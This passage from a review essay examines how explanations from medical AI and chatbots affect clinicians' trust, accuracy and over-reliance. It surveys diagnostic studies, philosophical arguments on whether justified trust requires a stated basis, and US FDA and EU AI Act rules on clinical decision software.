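| | Correct diagnoses | Seconds per case | Mental effort | Trust, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 | 6.87 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 | 8.35 | 3.53 |
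| Table | 96.8% | 88 | 7.34 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 | 7.92 | 4.17 |
| More reliable system | 97.5% | 88 | 7.95 | 4.66 |
| Less reliable system | 95.5% | 102 | 7.28 | 2.72 |

The format significantly affected trust, time and effort, but not accuracy. Doctors trusted the highlighted text much more than the table and made almost the same number of correct diagnoses with both. Chu and colleagues had predicted that doctors would trust highlighted text the least. One reason doctors gave for preferring it was that it was the most familiar format from existing chatbots, so some of the trust may have come from habit.

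Reliability affected accuracy, which was 0.975 with the more reliable system and 0.955 with the less reliable one. Each figure covers 440 decisions, so the number of mistakes rose from about 11 to about 20. The article does not report how many suggestions were wrong at each level, so readers cannot calculate how often doctors followed a wrong one. Doctors clearly noticed the difference, since their trust fell by almost two points. The decision tree was the fastest format with the more reliable system, at 79 seconds per case, but took 107 seconds with the less reliable one. The table's time rose only from 85 to 91 seconds. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors spent the extra time checking the advice.

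Nearly every answer was correct, so the experiment had little room to detect a benefit from any format. More importantly, every doctor received an explanation for every case, so the study compares ways of presenting reasons but cannot show whether having reasons helps.

The same limit applies to *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026), which compared a chatbot with a dashboard of charts. Both explained the predictions of the same heart disease model by the same methods. The analysis covers only five people, among them a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student and students of public health. They found the chatbot easier and clearer, and felt they understood it better, by a median of two points on a five-point scale, but they did not trust it more than the dashboard.

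The chatbot did help with one task, identifying which finding had most influenced the prediction for a particular patient. Four of the five participants answered correctly with the chatbot, but with the dashboard all five instead named the finding that mattered most across all patients. One participant, however, thought that the language model running the chat had made the predictions, which came from a separate and much simpler program. A clinician who made this mistake could read a clear explanation and then judge the reliability of the wrong system.

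### Trust in right and wrong diagnoses

The DiagLink study compared physicians' trust in correct and incorrect diagnoses. In each of twelve consultations, the system took the history from a person playing a patient and proposed three diagnoses. A physician reviewed the history and the diagnoses, with the evidence laid out as text and as a graph, and rated their trust in each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged 81.00 for the 17 diagnoses that experts judged correct and 29.74 for the 19 they judged incorrect.

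The physicians trusted correct diagnoses far more than incorrect ones, but the reasons may explain little of this gap. The physicians had the patient's history, so they could compare each diagnosis with their own opinion. They also saw the diagnoses in threes, and a wrong diagnosis is easier to reject when it is shown with a better one. The system's likelihood scores averaged 66.76 for correct diagnoses and 35.79 for incorrect ones, so a physician who simply followed those scores would have shown a similar pattern. Nobody rated their trust in the same diagnoses shown without the evidence.

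The DiagLink team also tested whether seeing the system's diagnoses early made physicians stick to them. A second version withheld the diagnoses until the physician asked for them. Physicians' first choice was correct in 10 of 12 cases with this version and in 9 of 12 with the ordinary one. The team concludes that the system has no noticeable anchoring effect, but twelve cases could reveal only a very large one.

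Even when measured well, trust only partly predicts what doctors do. Barbu and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance.

### The same task with reasons and without

Doctors in many evaluations rate only a version of the system that explains its reasoning. In *Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (Tabassum and Kaiser, 2025), for instance, 17 physicians gave generally favourable ratings to a chatbot that sets out its reasoning. Such ratings do not show what the physicians would have thought of its conclusions without the reasoning.

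In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, before most medical chatbots existed, Jabbour and colleagues compared AI predictions with and without explanations. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians used an image model to help diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The researchers had deliberately biased some of its predictions. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The explanations were X-rays with the most influential regions highlighted. They could show that an irrelevant region had affected the prediction, but they gave no argument for a clinician to follow.

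Written reasons might protect clinicians better. To find out, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 radiologists in the United States diagnose 20 patients from a short description and a scan. A control group worked without a model. The other radiologists received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms:

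- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis

The table shows how accurate each group was compared with the control group and how often its members gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list, GPT-4's diagnosis is the first one on it. A range means the figure depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

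| Form of advice | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw a nearly bare diagnosis. This is some of the most direct evidence that reasons help clinicians.

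Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. It probably did so less than the overall gain suggests, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the single diagnosis. GPT-4 also gave slightly better advice when it reasoned step by step, with 16 of 20 diagnoses correct instead of 15. The benefit remained after the team adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right, but it was no longer significant in a stricter comparison limited to cases in which all three forms were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis. These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

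The study also comes close to testing whether radiologists weigh the reasons or merely notice them. When the step-by-step advice named the right disease, radiologists followed it in 90.8% of cases if the explanation was correct and in 94.0% if it was not. However, these were different patients, and some diagnoses may have been obvious from the scan regardless of the text. The most dangerous combination, wrong advice with a correct explanation, never occurred in the step-by-step group. It did occur in the group that saw five diagnoses, where radiologists followed the advice 63.3% of the time.

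Across many kinds of decisions, explanations have helped less than Spitzer and colleagues' main result suggests. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions didn't improve it further.

### When the advice is wrong

Training in AI does not reliably protect doctors from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of physicians who had such training and were free to ignore the model. One group received error-free ChatGPT suggestions on six cases, and the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. If the whole difference arose in the three altered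 cases, the errors lowered accuracy in those cases by an average of about 23 percentage points.

AI-Rx presents the result as a loss caused by exposure to AI. But both groups had AI advice, so the comparison measures the harm from errors in that advice. It does not show that these physicians would have done better without AI.

Doctors can defer to a machine's conclusion even when it is only a single category. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale, supposedly with the help of a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

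These results are evidence against a strong version of the claim that clinicians will not accept unexplained advice. After ten good suggestions, many accepted bad ones that contradicted what they would otherwise have seen themselves. The experiment's error rate was far higher than a hospital would knowingly tolerate, and no patient's health depended on the answers.

Evidence from a real clinic is more reassuring, though less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports the trial of PreA, the Chinese chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers looked for signs that specialists had copied its assessments, but a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used PreA from those of doctors whose patients had not. Nor did the notes differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. These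 results make wholesale copying unlikely, but they would not reveal a few cases in which a doctor adopted a mistake. They also would not show whether doctors followed the chatbot if it usually suggested what they would have decided anyway.

Doctors can also underuse good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. A design that made doctors more sceptical of all advice would worsen this problem.

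### How support makes a wrong answer convincing

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), the same kind of cited evidence helped physicians when the system was right and seems to have misled them when it was wrong. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct, and then kept or changed their own answer.

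Overall, CORA helped physicians raise their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The next table covers the cases in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
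| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The right-hand column supports the original claim about clinicians. Physicians usually rejected answers that seemed to have no support, and as a result they kept a wrong answer of their own in 33 of 50 cases. The left-hand column shows the risk of giving them the support they want. When a wrong answer seemed to have support, they gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases.

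Nobody randomly assigned the citations, so the apparent support may not have caused all of this. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have judged the citations more generously. Some questions may also have been hard in a way that caused CORA, its sources and the physician all to err. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to attach different citations to the same wrong answer.

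The physicians had reason to put more trust in answers with supporting citations. On 192 questions that three physicians each rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But about four in five answers had apparent support, and the percentages imply that these included about 11 of the roughly 24 wrong answers. A physician who used citations to screen out errors would have missed nearly half of them.

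A stated reason can mislead doctors. Most replies that give sensible reasons may be right, so doctors learn to check them less carefully, and the errors they miss are the ones that come with sensible reasons. ChatGPT Health made this kind of error in its asthma replies, which gave true reasons for the wrong advice.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a differential diagnosis can mislead by looking complete, which would explain why radiologists who saw five diagnoses so often followed a wrong first choice. In earlier research on fault trees, which are branching lists of things that can go wrong, people failed to notice when branches were missing. A list of five diseases may likewise discourage a doctor from thinking of a sixth. The reflux patient's list, with four forms of reflux and no heart disease, could have had this effect on a busy physician. This explanation is a conjecture, because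 the list and the step-by-step reasoning also differed in other ways.

People may also treat agreement between pieces of evidence as proof. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with advice based on photographs and technical specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. Participants who saw that the sources agreed followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong. Seeing them disagree did not change their decisions. The experiment did not test clinicians, but a medical reply can create the same impression by explaining that the symptoms and the response to a drug both point to reflux. That agreement is weak evidence for reflux if heart disease could also produce both findings.

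Checking a reply's reasons also takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review from September 2026, reports that people defer to an algorithm more readily when its output is harder to verify independently. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, the single diagnoses averaged 63 words and the five-disease lists averaged 209. A longer rationale gives doctors more to check, and a doctor with ten minutes for a patient may take its length as a sign of careful reasoning.

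### Designs that may reduce over-reliance

One approach makes it harder for doctors to accept advice without thinking, for example by requiring them to commit to their own answer before seeing the system's. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reviews experiments in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced over-reliance but required more effort. However, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all recorded their own answer first, and many still abandoned a correct one when a citation seemed to contradict it.

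In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice far less often when it came with step-by-step reasoning than when it came with a list of five diseases, but no less often than when it gave a single diagnosis. A developer who has already decided to give reasons could therefore benefit from showing how one diagnosis follows from the findings, but leaving out the other diseases would hide dangerous alternatives. Step-by-step reasoning that also explains why each serious alternative was rejected might keep the advantages of both formats, but the experiment did not test this.

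*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. Editing a rationale to read smoothly could therefore remove signs that would have alerted a doctor to an error. The researchers behind the car experiment also propose that a system should show its separate assessments only when they conflict, state what the conflict means for its reliability, and explain the conflict instead of arguing for each side. They have not yet tested these proposals.

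A system could also present the evidence for and against several diagnoses instead of recommending one. Liedeker and colleagues describe this idea, which the computer scientist Tim Miller calls "evaluative AI". A related design asks for a person's opinion on each aspect of a decision and then discusses the points of disagreement. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, this design led to more appropriate reliance than ordinary explanations did. For the reflux patient, a doctor might have to state how strongly the tight chest suggests a heart problem before seeing the system's view. That would take longer than reading a sentence, but it would draw the doctor's attention to the most important finding.

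Better citations might address the problem that Chanda and colleagues found. *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2025) describes a system whose developers checked every reference by hand before the system could show it. The paper reports that scientific evidence helped 30 healthcare professionals adjust their trust and encouraged critical evaluation. The study assessed understanding, usefulness and trust, so it doesn't show how often the professionals would have rejected a wrong prediction. Checking by hand ensures that a reference exists and says what the system attributes to it, but not that it fits the patient.

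The physicians whom Liedeker and colleagues interviewed had asked for simpler information: how reliable the system was and how certain it was about each case. A randomised trial with ChatGPT-5.1, whose registration appears on Syfrah, is designed to test the effect of providing almost exactly this information. Physicians in one group see the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence level for each of six cases, while the others see only its recommendations. The colours can help only if confidence is lower when the model is wrong. This was true of DiagLink's likelihood scores, but ChatGPT Health's stated confidence did not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same vignette, so colour-coding it would only make an uninformative number more noticeable.

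## Whether justified trust requires a stated basis

Patients and clinicians often accept advice without reasons, and sometimes accept bad advice because it comes with good ones. Neither fact settles whether they ought to act on a reply that gives no basis. The case against doing so fits into a short argument:

1. Whoever acts on medical advice must answer for it.
2. People can answer only for what they can check.
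3. Checking advice about a single patient requires its basis.
4. So nobody should act on medical advice that comes without its basis.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but scholars disagree about all three. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. Much of this debate concerns programs that read images or predict risks, where an "explanation" usually means an account of why the program produced its output. A diagnostic basis describes the patient's findings and the diseases that could explain them. Some arguments against requiring an explanation of the program's output do not apply to requiring a diagnostic basis.

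### Who has to answer

Answering for a decision can mean giving reasons for it or taking the blame if it goes wrong, and doctors do both. If a doctor treats a patient for reflux and the patient turns out to have had a heart attack, telling the family that the software suggested reflux is not an adequate answer.

Other people can share the blame with the doctor. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their products. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Even if the groups succeed, a doctor will still have to explain why they relied on the product for a particular patient.

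Nobody can demand such an explanation from a person at home who takes a reflux drug on a chatbot's advice. For patients, the argument is about prudence rather than professional duty, because they bear the consequences.

Suppose a system with an excellent record warns, without giving reasons, that a patient may have a heart problem. A doctor who ignores the warning and sends the patient home is responsible for that decision, just as they would be for following the advice. The argument that trust requires a stated basis assumes that rejecting unexplained advice is the safe choice, but rejecting it can be more dangerous than following it.

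### Checking the advice or its source

Doctors are responsible every day for decisions based on information they cannot check in detail. A doctor who acts on a potassium result has not watched the laboratory measure it, but has good reason to rely on the laboratory. One can check a conclusion by examining the reasons for it or the record of whoever supplied it.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often knows little about causes, and that rigorous tests of whether a treatment works are often more dependable than theories of why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. London concluded that preferring a less accurate system because it gives explanations puts patients at risk.

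Durán and Jongsma similarly argued in 2021 that a person can be justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, even if nobody can follow the process. Evidence of reliability can come from testing, earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

The comparison with drugs supports less than it seems to. A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen points out that doctors know what they weighed when they prescribed lithium. They might not prescribe it to a patient who differed greatly from the people in the trials. They cannot explain how the drug works, but they can give a diagnostic basis for prescribing it.

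A home pregnancy test is a better precedent. It gives a result without an explanation, and people reasonably act on it because manufacturers have measured how often it is wrong. So the premise that people can take responsibility only for what they can check is plausible if checking how reliable the source is counts as checking. The argument then needs a reason why that kind of check is not enough for medical dialogue systems.

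At present, justified trust in these systems does require a stated basis, because few of them have a track record like that of a pregnancy test. Software that works in one place can fail in another. Blackman and Veerapen cite a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during its development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many photographs that the program could not grade. Blackman and Veerapen reply that good documentation would reveal such limits, and that a clinician can compare a patient with the people in the training data. This may work for a program with one task and published data, but is hardly possible for a general-purpose language model trained on a vast and largely undisclosed collection of text.

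The track record also has to belong to the system the patient is using. In the tests on the ChatGPT Health vignettes, even the wording and answer format greatly affected how many emergencies the models under-triaged. Developers also replace the underlying models, as the AMIE team did partway through its Boston study, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same between the trial and the pharmacy. London's position could justify relying on a stable, well-tested system that gives no reasons, but it does not yet justify relying on most chatbots in an emergency.

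Durán and Jongsma also accept that a result's reliability does not by itself justify acting on it. Someone still has to decide what is desirable for the patient, for example whether to test the heart first.

### Whether this patient is an exception

A good average can hide a group of patients for whom the system does badly. The figures in this example are invented.

| Patients | Number | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy |
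|---|---|---|---|
| Typical symptoms | 900 | 890 | 98.9% |
| Unusual symptoms | 100 | 60 | 60.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

A patient with unusual symptoms who relies on the 95% figure will be far too confident. Doctors, for example, are more likely to miss a heart attack when the patient has no chest pain.

A defender of reliability can answer that developers should publish the accuracy for each group. That would help, but a patient belongs to many groups at once, by age, sex, symptoms and other illnesses. As the groups become more specific, they contain fewer earlier patients, until there is no useful record for patients like this one and only reasoning about the individual remains.

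The difference matters most when a doctor and a system disagree. Suppose that only two diagnoses are possible, that the doctor is right with probability *d* and the system with probability *s*, and that their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and

probability that the system is right = s(1 − d) ÷ [s(1 − d) + d(1 − s)]

If a doctor is right 80% of the time and a system is right 95% of the time, the probability that the system is right when they disagree is 0.19 ÷ 0.23, or about 83%, so the doctor should defer to the system. If the patient belongs to the group for which the system is right only 60% of the time, the probability is 0.12 ÷ 0.44, or about 27%, so the doctor should not defer.

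One author in Blackman and Veerapen's review argues that a physician can be in a "rationally irresolvable situation" when an opaque system contradicts them. A calculation from accuracy rates resolves the conflict if the doctor knows which rate applies to the case, but often they do not. A stated basis could then help. For example, if the system's list of findings left out the patient's tight chest, the doctor would have a reason to treat the case as an exception.

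Doctors can also check a diagnosis without seeing the system's reasons, by taking the history again, examining the patient and ordering an ECG. The premise that checking requires the basis is therefore false for a doctor who has the patient, the equipment and the time. It is closer to true for someone alone with a chatbot, who may have nothing to examine except the system's reasons, but that person is also less able than a doctor to notice what those reasons leave out.

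Blackman and Veerapen think clinicians do not need an explanation, because those with other information can weigh the system's bare answer against it, and those without any could not assess an explanation either. But most doctors have incomplete information and limited time, and a reason can show them what to check. If a system replied "I suspect reflux, because exertion does not bring on the pain", a doctor could see that nobody had asked about exertion.

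### False assurance about a single case

Even where a basis would help, a system's explanation may not be good enough to serve as one. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called explainable AI a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. Their examples included heat maps, like the highlighted X-rays that Jabbour and colleagues later tested. A heat map shows which region influenced the program but not what about that region mattered. A doctor who sees colour over a diseased part of the lung may assume that the program detected the disease, when it could have responded to something else in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough validation instead and warned against requiring explanations.

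Language models can now produce fluent medical rationales. A sentence is easier to dispute than a coloured patch on an image, because it states something that may be false. But a written rationale can still give false assurance, since it may not report what determined the reply, and apparent support has led physicians to give up correct answers. Requiring systems to state reasons would not by itself ensure that anyone could check the advice.

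Ghassemi and colleagues acknowledged that explanations can help developers examine a system across many patients. In a well-known case, a model that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be had learned to rate patients with asthma as safer. Those patients had done well because doctors gave them intensive care, so a hospital that used the model to decide who needed such care could have withheld it from people with asthma.

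London replied that the model was not necessarily wrong, because it had estimated the risk of death under standard treatment. With better data on treatment, it would have learned how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. That is true, but somebody first had to notice the problem, and a readable rule made that easier.

Blackman and Veerapen add a mathematical objection to requiring explanations. If *A* is the set of all algorithms that could do a task and *E* is the subset that can be explained, then

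best performance in E ≤ best performance in A

Requiring algorithms to state a basis for their diagnoses restricts the choice of algorithm, which can never improve the best option. But this has little bearing on real products, because nobody knows the best possible algorithm and developers choose among those they can build and test. The best algorithm that states a basis may also perform as well as the best one overall. If performance means patients' health, an explanation that helps a doctor catch an error is part of the performance. There is some evidence that the requirement lowers performance, but only from the small models trained on *EarlyDx*.

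### Contesting the advice

Giving reasons may be valuable even if it does not make decisions more accurate. If a reply states the symptoms it relied on, a patient can object to one they do not have, but a patient who reads only "I suspect reflux" has nothing specific to correct.

Several writers in Blackman and Veerapen's review regard a stated basis as a matter of justice, because patients should be able to understand and appeal decisions about their care. Their opponents reply that fairness requires good reasons for the decision and a chance to challenge it, which doctors can provide even if one of their tools is opaque. This reply is strong when a doctor makes the decision. But a person who consults only a chatbot can appeal only to that chatbot, which may change its answer whether or not the objection is sound.

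Informed consent is a weaker argument for requiring a stated basis. Patients can agree to a treatment without knowing how it works, as long as they understand its risks and benefits. Blackman and Veerapen go further and compare an opaque system's diagnosis with two kinds that doctors already give. Doctors diagnose idiopathic diseases without knowing the cause, and when no test can confirm a disease, they diagnose it by exclusion, ruling out the alternatives. Blackman and Veerapen suspect that objecting only to the machine's diagnosis is a double standard.

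Diagnoses of exclusion and diagnoses of idiopathic disease both normally have a diagnostic basis. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list the diseases considered and explain what ruled each one out. For an idiopathic disease, the doctor can say which findings identify it, though not what caused it. These cases show that patients can consent without a causal explanation, but not that they can consent without being told the findings and the alternative diagnoses considered.

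### Whether doctors meet the standard

Doctors often give advice without stating a basis for it, so a rule against acting on such advice would often require people to ignore their doctors. The doctor in the reflux consultation gave no reasons either. Patients may not notice when reasons are missing if, as Cadario and colleagues argued, they overestimate how well they understand a doctor's decisions.

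Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025) found similar disagreement in their review of 58 articles, *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*. Some authors thought that physicians need not understand every part of a system if its results have been validated. Others warned against turning physicians into technicians who blindly follow a machine. According to one article, explaining one's reasoning is essential to being a physician, and AI can never do it in the same way.

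MYCIN reported the steps that led to its conclusions more faithfully than most people can, so "never" is too strong if the point is to report those steps. But doctors differ from software in other ways. They have passed examinations and worked under supervision, and they can lose their licences. A doctor's blind spot also affects mainly that doctor's patients, whereas a fault in a popular model may recur in thousands of conversations before anyone finds it. These differences justify stricter testing of software, but they do not show that software must give reasons in every reply when doctors need not.

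A fairer standard would require both doctors and dialogue systems to give the basis for a diagnosis when the patient asks, or when a mistake could cause serious harm. Most doctors could meet this standard, and so could a system designed to do so.

### Trusting a machine

Hatherley argued in 2020 that people can rely on medical AI but cannot properly trust it, because trust is a relationship with someone who can take responsibility. For example, a person whose alarm clock breaks may be disappointed but has not been betrayed. Hatherley worried that if patients have to rely on such systems, trust between patients and clinicians will suffer.

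If Hatherley is right, no diagnostic basis could make a system trustworthy in his sense, because software that gives reasons is still not responsible for them. The proper object of trust would be the doctor who chose the system or the company that tested it. The dispute is partly about the word "trust", since people clearly can trust software in the sense that questionnaires measure. But a chatbot that writes "I'm worried about your chest pain" may lead a patient to believe that someone is concerned when nobody is. The chatbot also cannot accept blame for its advice, so a person or a company has to.

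### How much support the advice needs

The original argument is too strong, but a weaker version holds. People who act on medical advice need good grounds for thinking that it suits this patient. Those grounds can come from a relevant record of reliability, an independent examination, or a basis that the reader can assess.

How good the grounds for trusting advice must be depends on what the advice recommends. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients with certain symptoms have an acute heart problem. If a system tells all of them to have their heart checked today, 90 will spend an afternoon on tests that find nothing, and 10 may owe their lives to the advice. If it tells all of them to take a reflux drug and wait, it will put those 10 in danger, even though reflux is the more likely diagnosis. It can therefore be reasonable to follow an unexplained warning from a source whose unexplained reassurance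 one should reject. This reasoning has a limit, since excessive caution also does harm.

### United States law

US law does not require all medical software to state its basis, but developers can avoid device regulation for some products by doing so. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, excludes certain decision software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance dated 29 January, explains the four conditions. The software must:

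- not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as an ECG trace
- display or analyse medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines
- support a health professional's decisions or give that professional recommendations
- enable the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails a condition can still be legal, but it counts as a device, and its maker may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. The two routes roughly match the two kinds of checking, in which either the professional examines the reasons or the regulator examines the product.

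The FDA's idea of a basis partly overlaps with that of a diagnostic basis. Its recommendations are not binding, and developers may enable independent review in other ways.

| Part of a diagnostic basis | What the FDA recommends for independent review |
|---|---|
| Findings used | Identify the information the software needs, and point out missing or unexpected values |
| Diseases considered | No separate recommendation |
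| How the findings were weighed | Make clear how the software's logic applied to this patient |
| How the advice follows | For example, show how the patient's details match a guideline's criteria for a treatment |
| Not part of a diagnostic basis | Describe the development data and the results of validation studies |

London would approve of the last row because it gives professionals evidence about the system's record. The FDA also describes software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker discloses that the algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases at ten sites. Despite the large dataset, the product would fail because the maker does not adequately disclose which information from the patient's record the software uses, how independent the validation data were, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

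A good explanation also cannot exempt software for urgent decisions from being classed as a medical device. The FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis, and that people are more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions when they must act quickly. A system that warns doctors of a possible heart attack therefore remains a device no matter how well it explains the warning.

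A single diagnosis usually fails the condition about recommendations, because the FDA expects software to offer options. But under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a program that gives doctors a differential diagnosis but names just one disease when the alternatives are highly improbable. "I suspect reflux" would probably not qualify, since nobody had ruled out a heart problem.

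FDA guidance suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. But with a language model, a user could pass such a test by reviewing a plausible rationale that does not reflect how the model produced the recommendation.

The rule is different for software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers. It meets the definition of a device, and stating the basis for its recommendations does not exempt it. Under some of its existing policies, the FDA does not enforce the device requirements for such software if it considers the product low-risk. Treating patients differently makes sense if the exemption depends on the reader's ability to judge the reasons, because patients often cannot judge them.

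It is less clear how the rules apply to a general-purpose chatbot. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the paper does not settle which functions of generative AI are devices.

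The FDA's discussion paper proposes ranking each function by how strongly it directs action and by the harm a wrong output could cause. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rank. Functions for patients might rank higher than the same functions for clinicians, because patients cannot check the output.

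The FDA is also considering whether to assess these products in much the same way as doctors, Axios reported in *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Innolitics lists the proposed tests, which cover whether a system recognises emergencies, asks the right follow-up questions, considers a complete list of diseases and admits uncertainty. Sending too many people to hospital would count against it. Developers would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, for example by having actors play patients, or by testing the system with real patients while hiding its output from their doctors.

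This approach is close to London's, since it relies mainly on proven performance. But testing the list of diseases would also identify a system that never lists heart disease, even if its replies to patients did not show the list.

### European Union law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases its duties on risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI in a medical device is high-risk if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. This covers most medical devices that use AI, though some in the lowest class, which manufacturers may certify themselves, can fall outside. Industry associations asked for device law alone to govern these products, but legislators kept both sets of rules.

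Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for "deployers", such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. These duties concern the professionals who use the system and do not require it to show patients which findings it used or which diseases it considered.

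Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision, as quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on certain high-risk systems and it has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

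Article 86 covers the systems in Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare, but not medical diagnosis in general. A patient whom an emergency department sent home on the basis of a triage system could therefore use it to ask the hospital for an explanation, but a patient whose doctor used a diagnostic device outside the list could not. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, adds that Article 86 matters only where EU data protection law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

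The explanation also comes after the decision. It could help the patient to complain, but it would not help them judge the advice beforehand.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Steptoe, and did not postpone the general transparency duties, which apply from August. The later dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

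| Duty | Medical systems it reaches | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Systems that converse with people | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | Emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for regulated products | Medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

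The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect on triage before December 2027. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. By October 2026, European Parliament Research had reported only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

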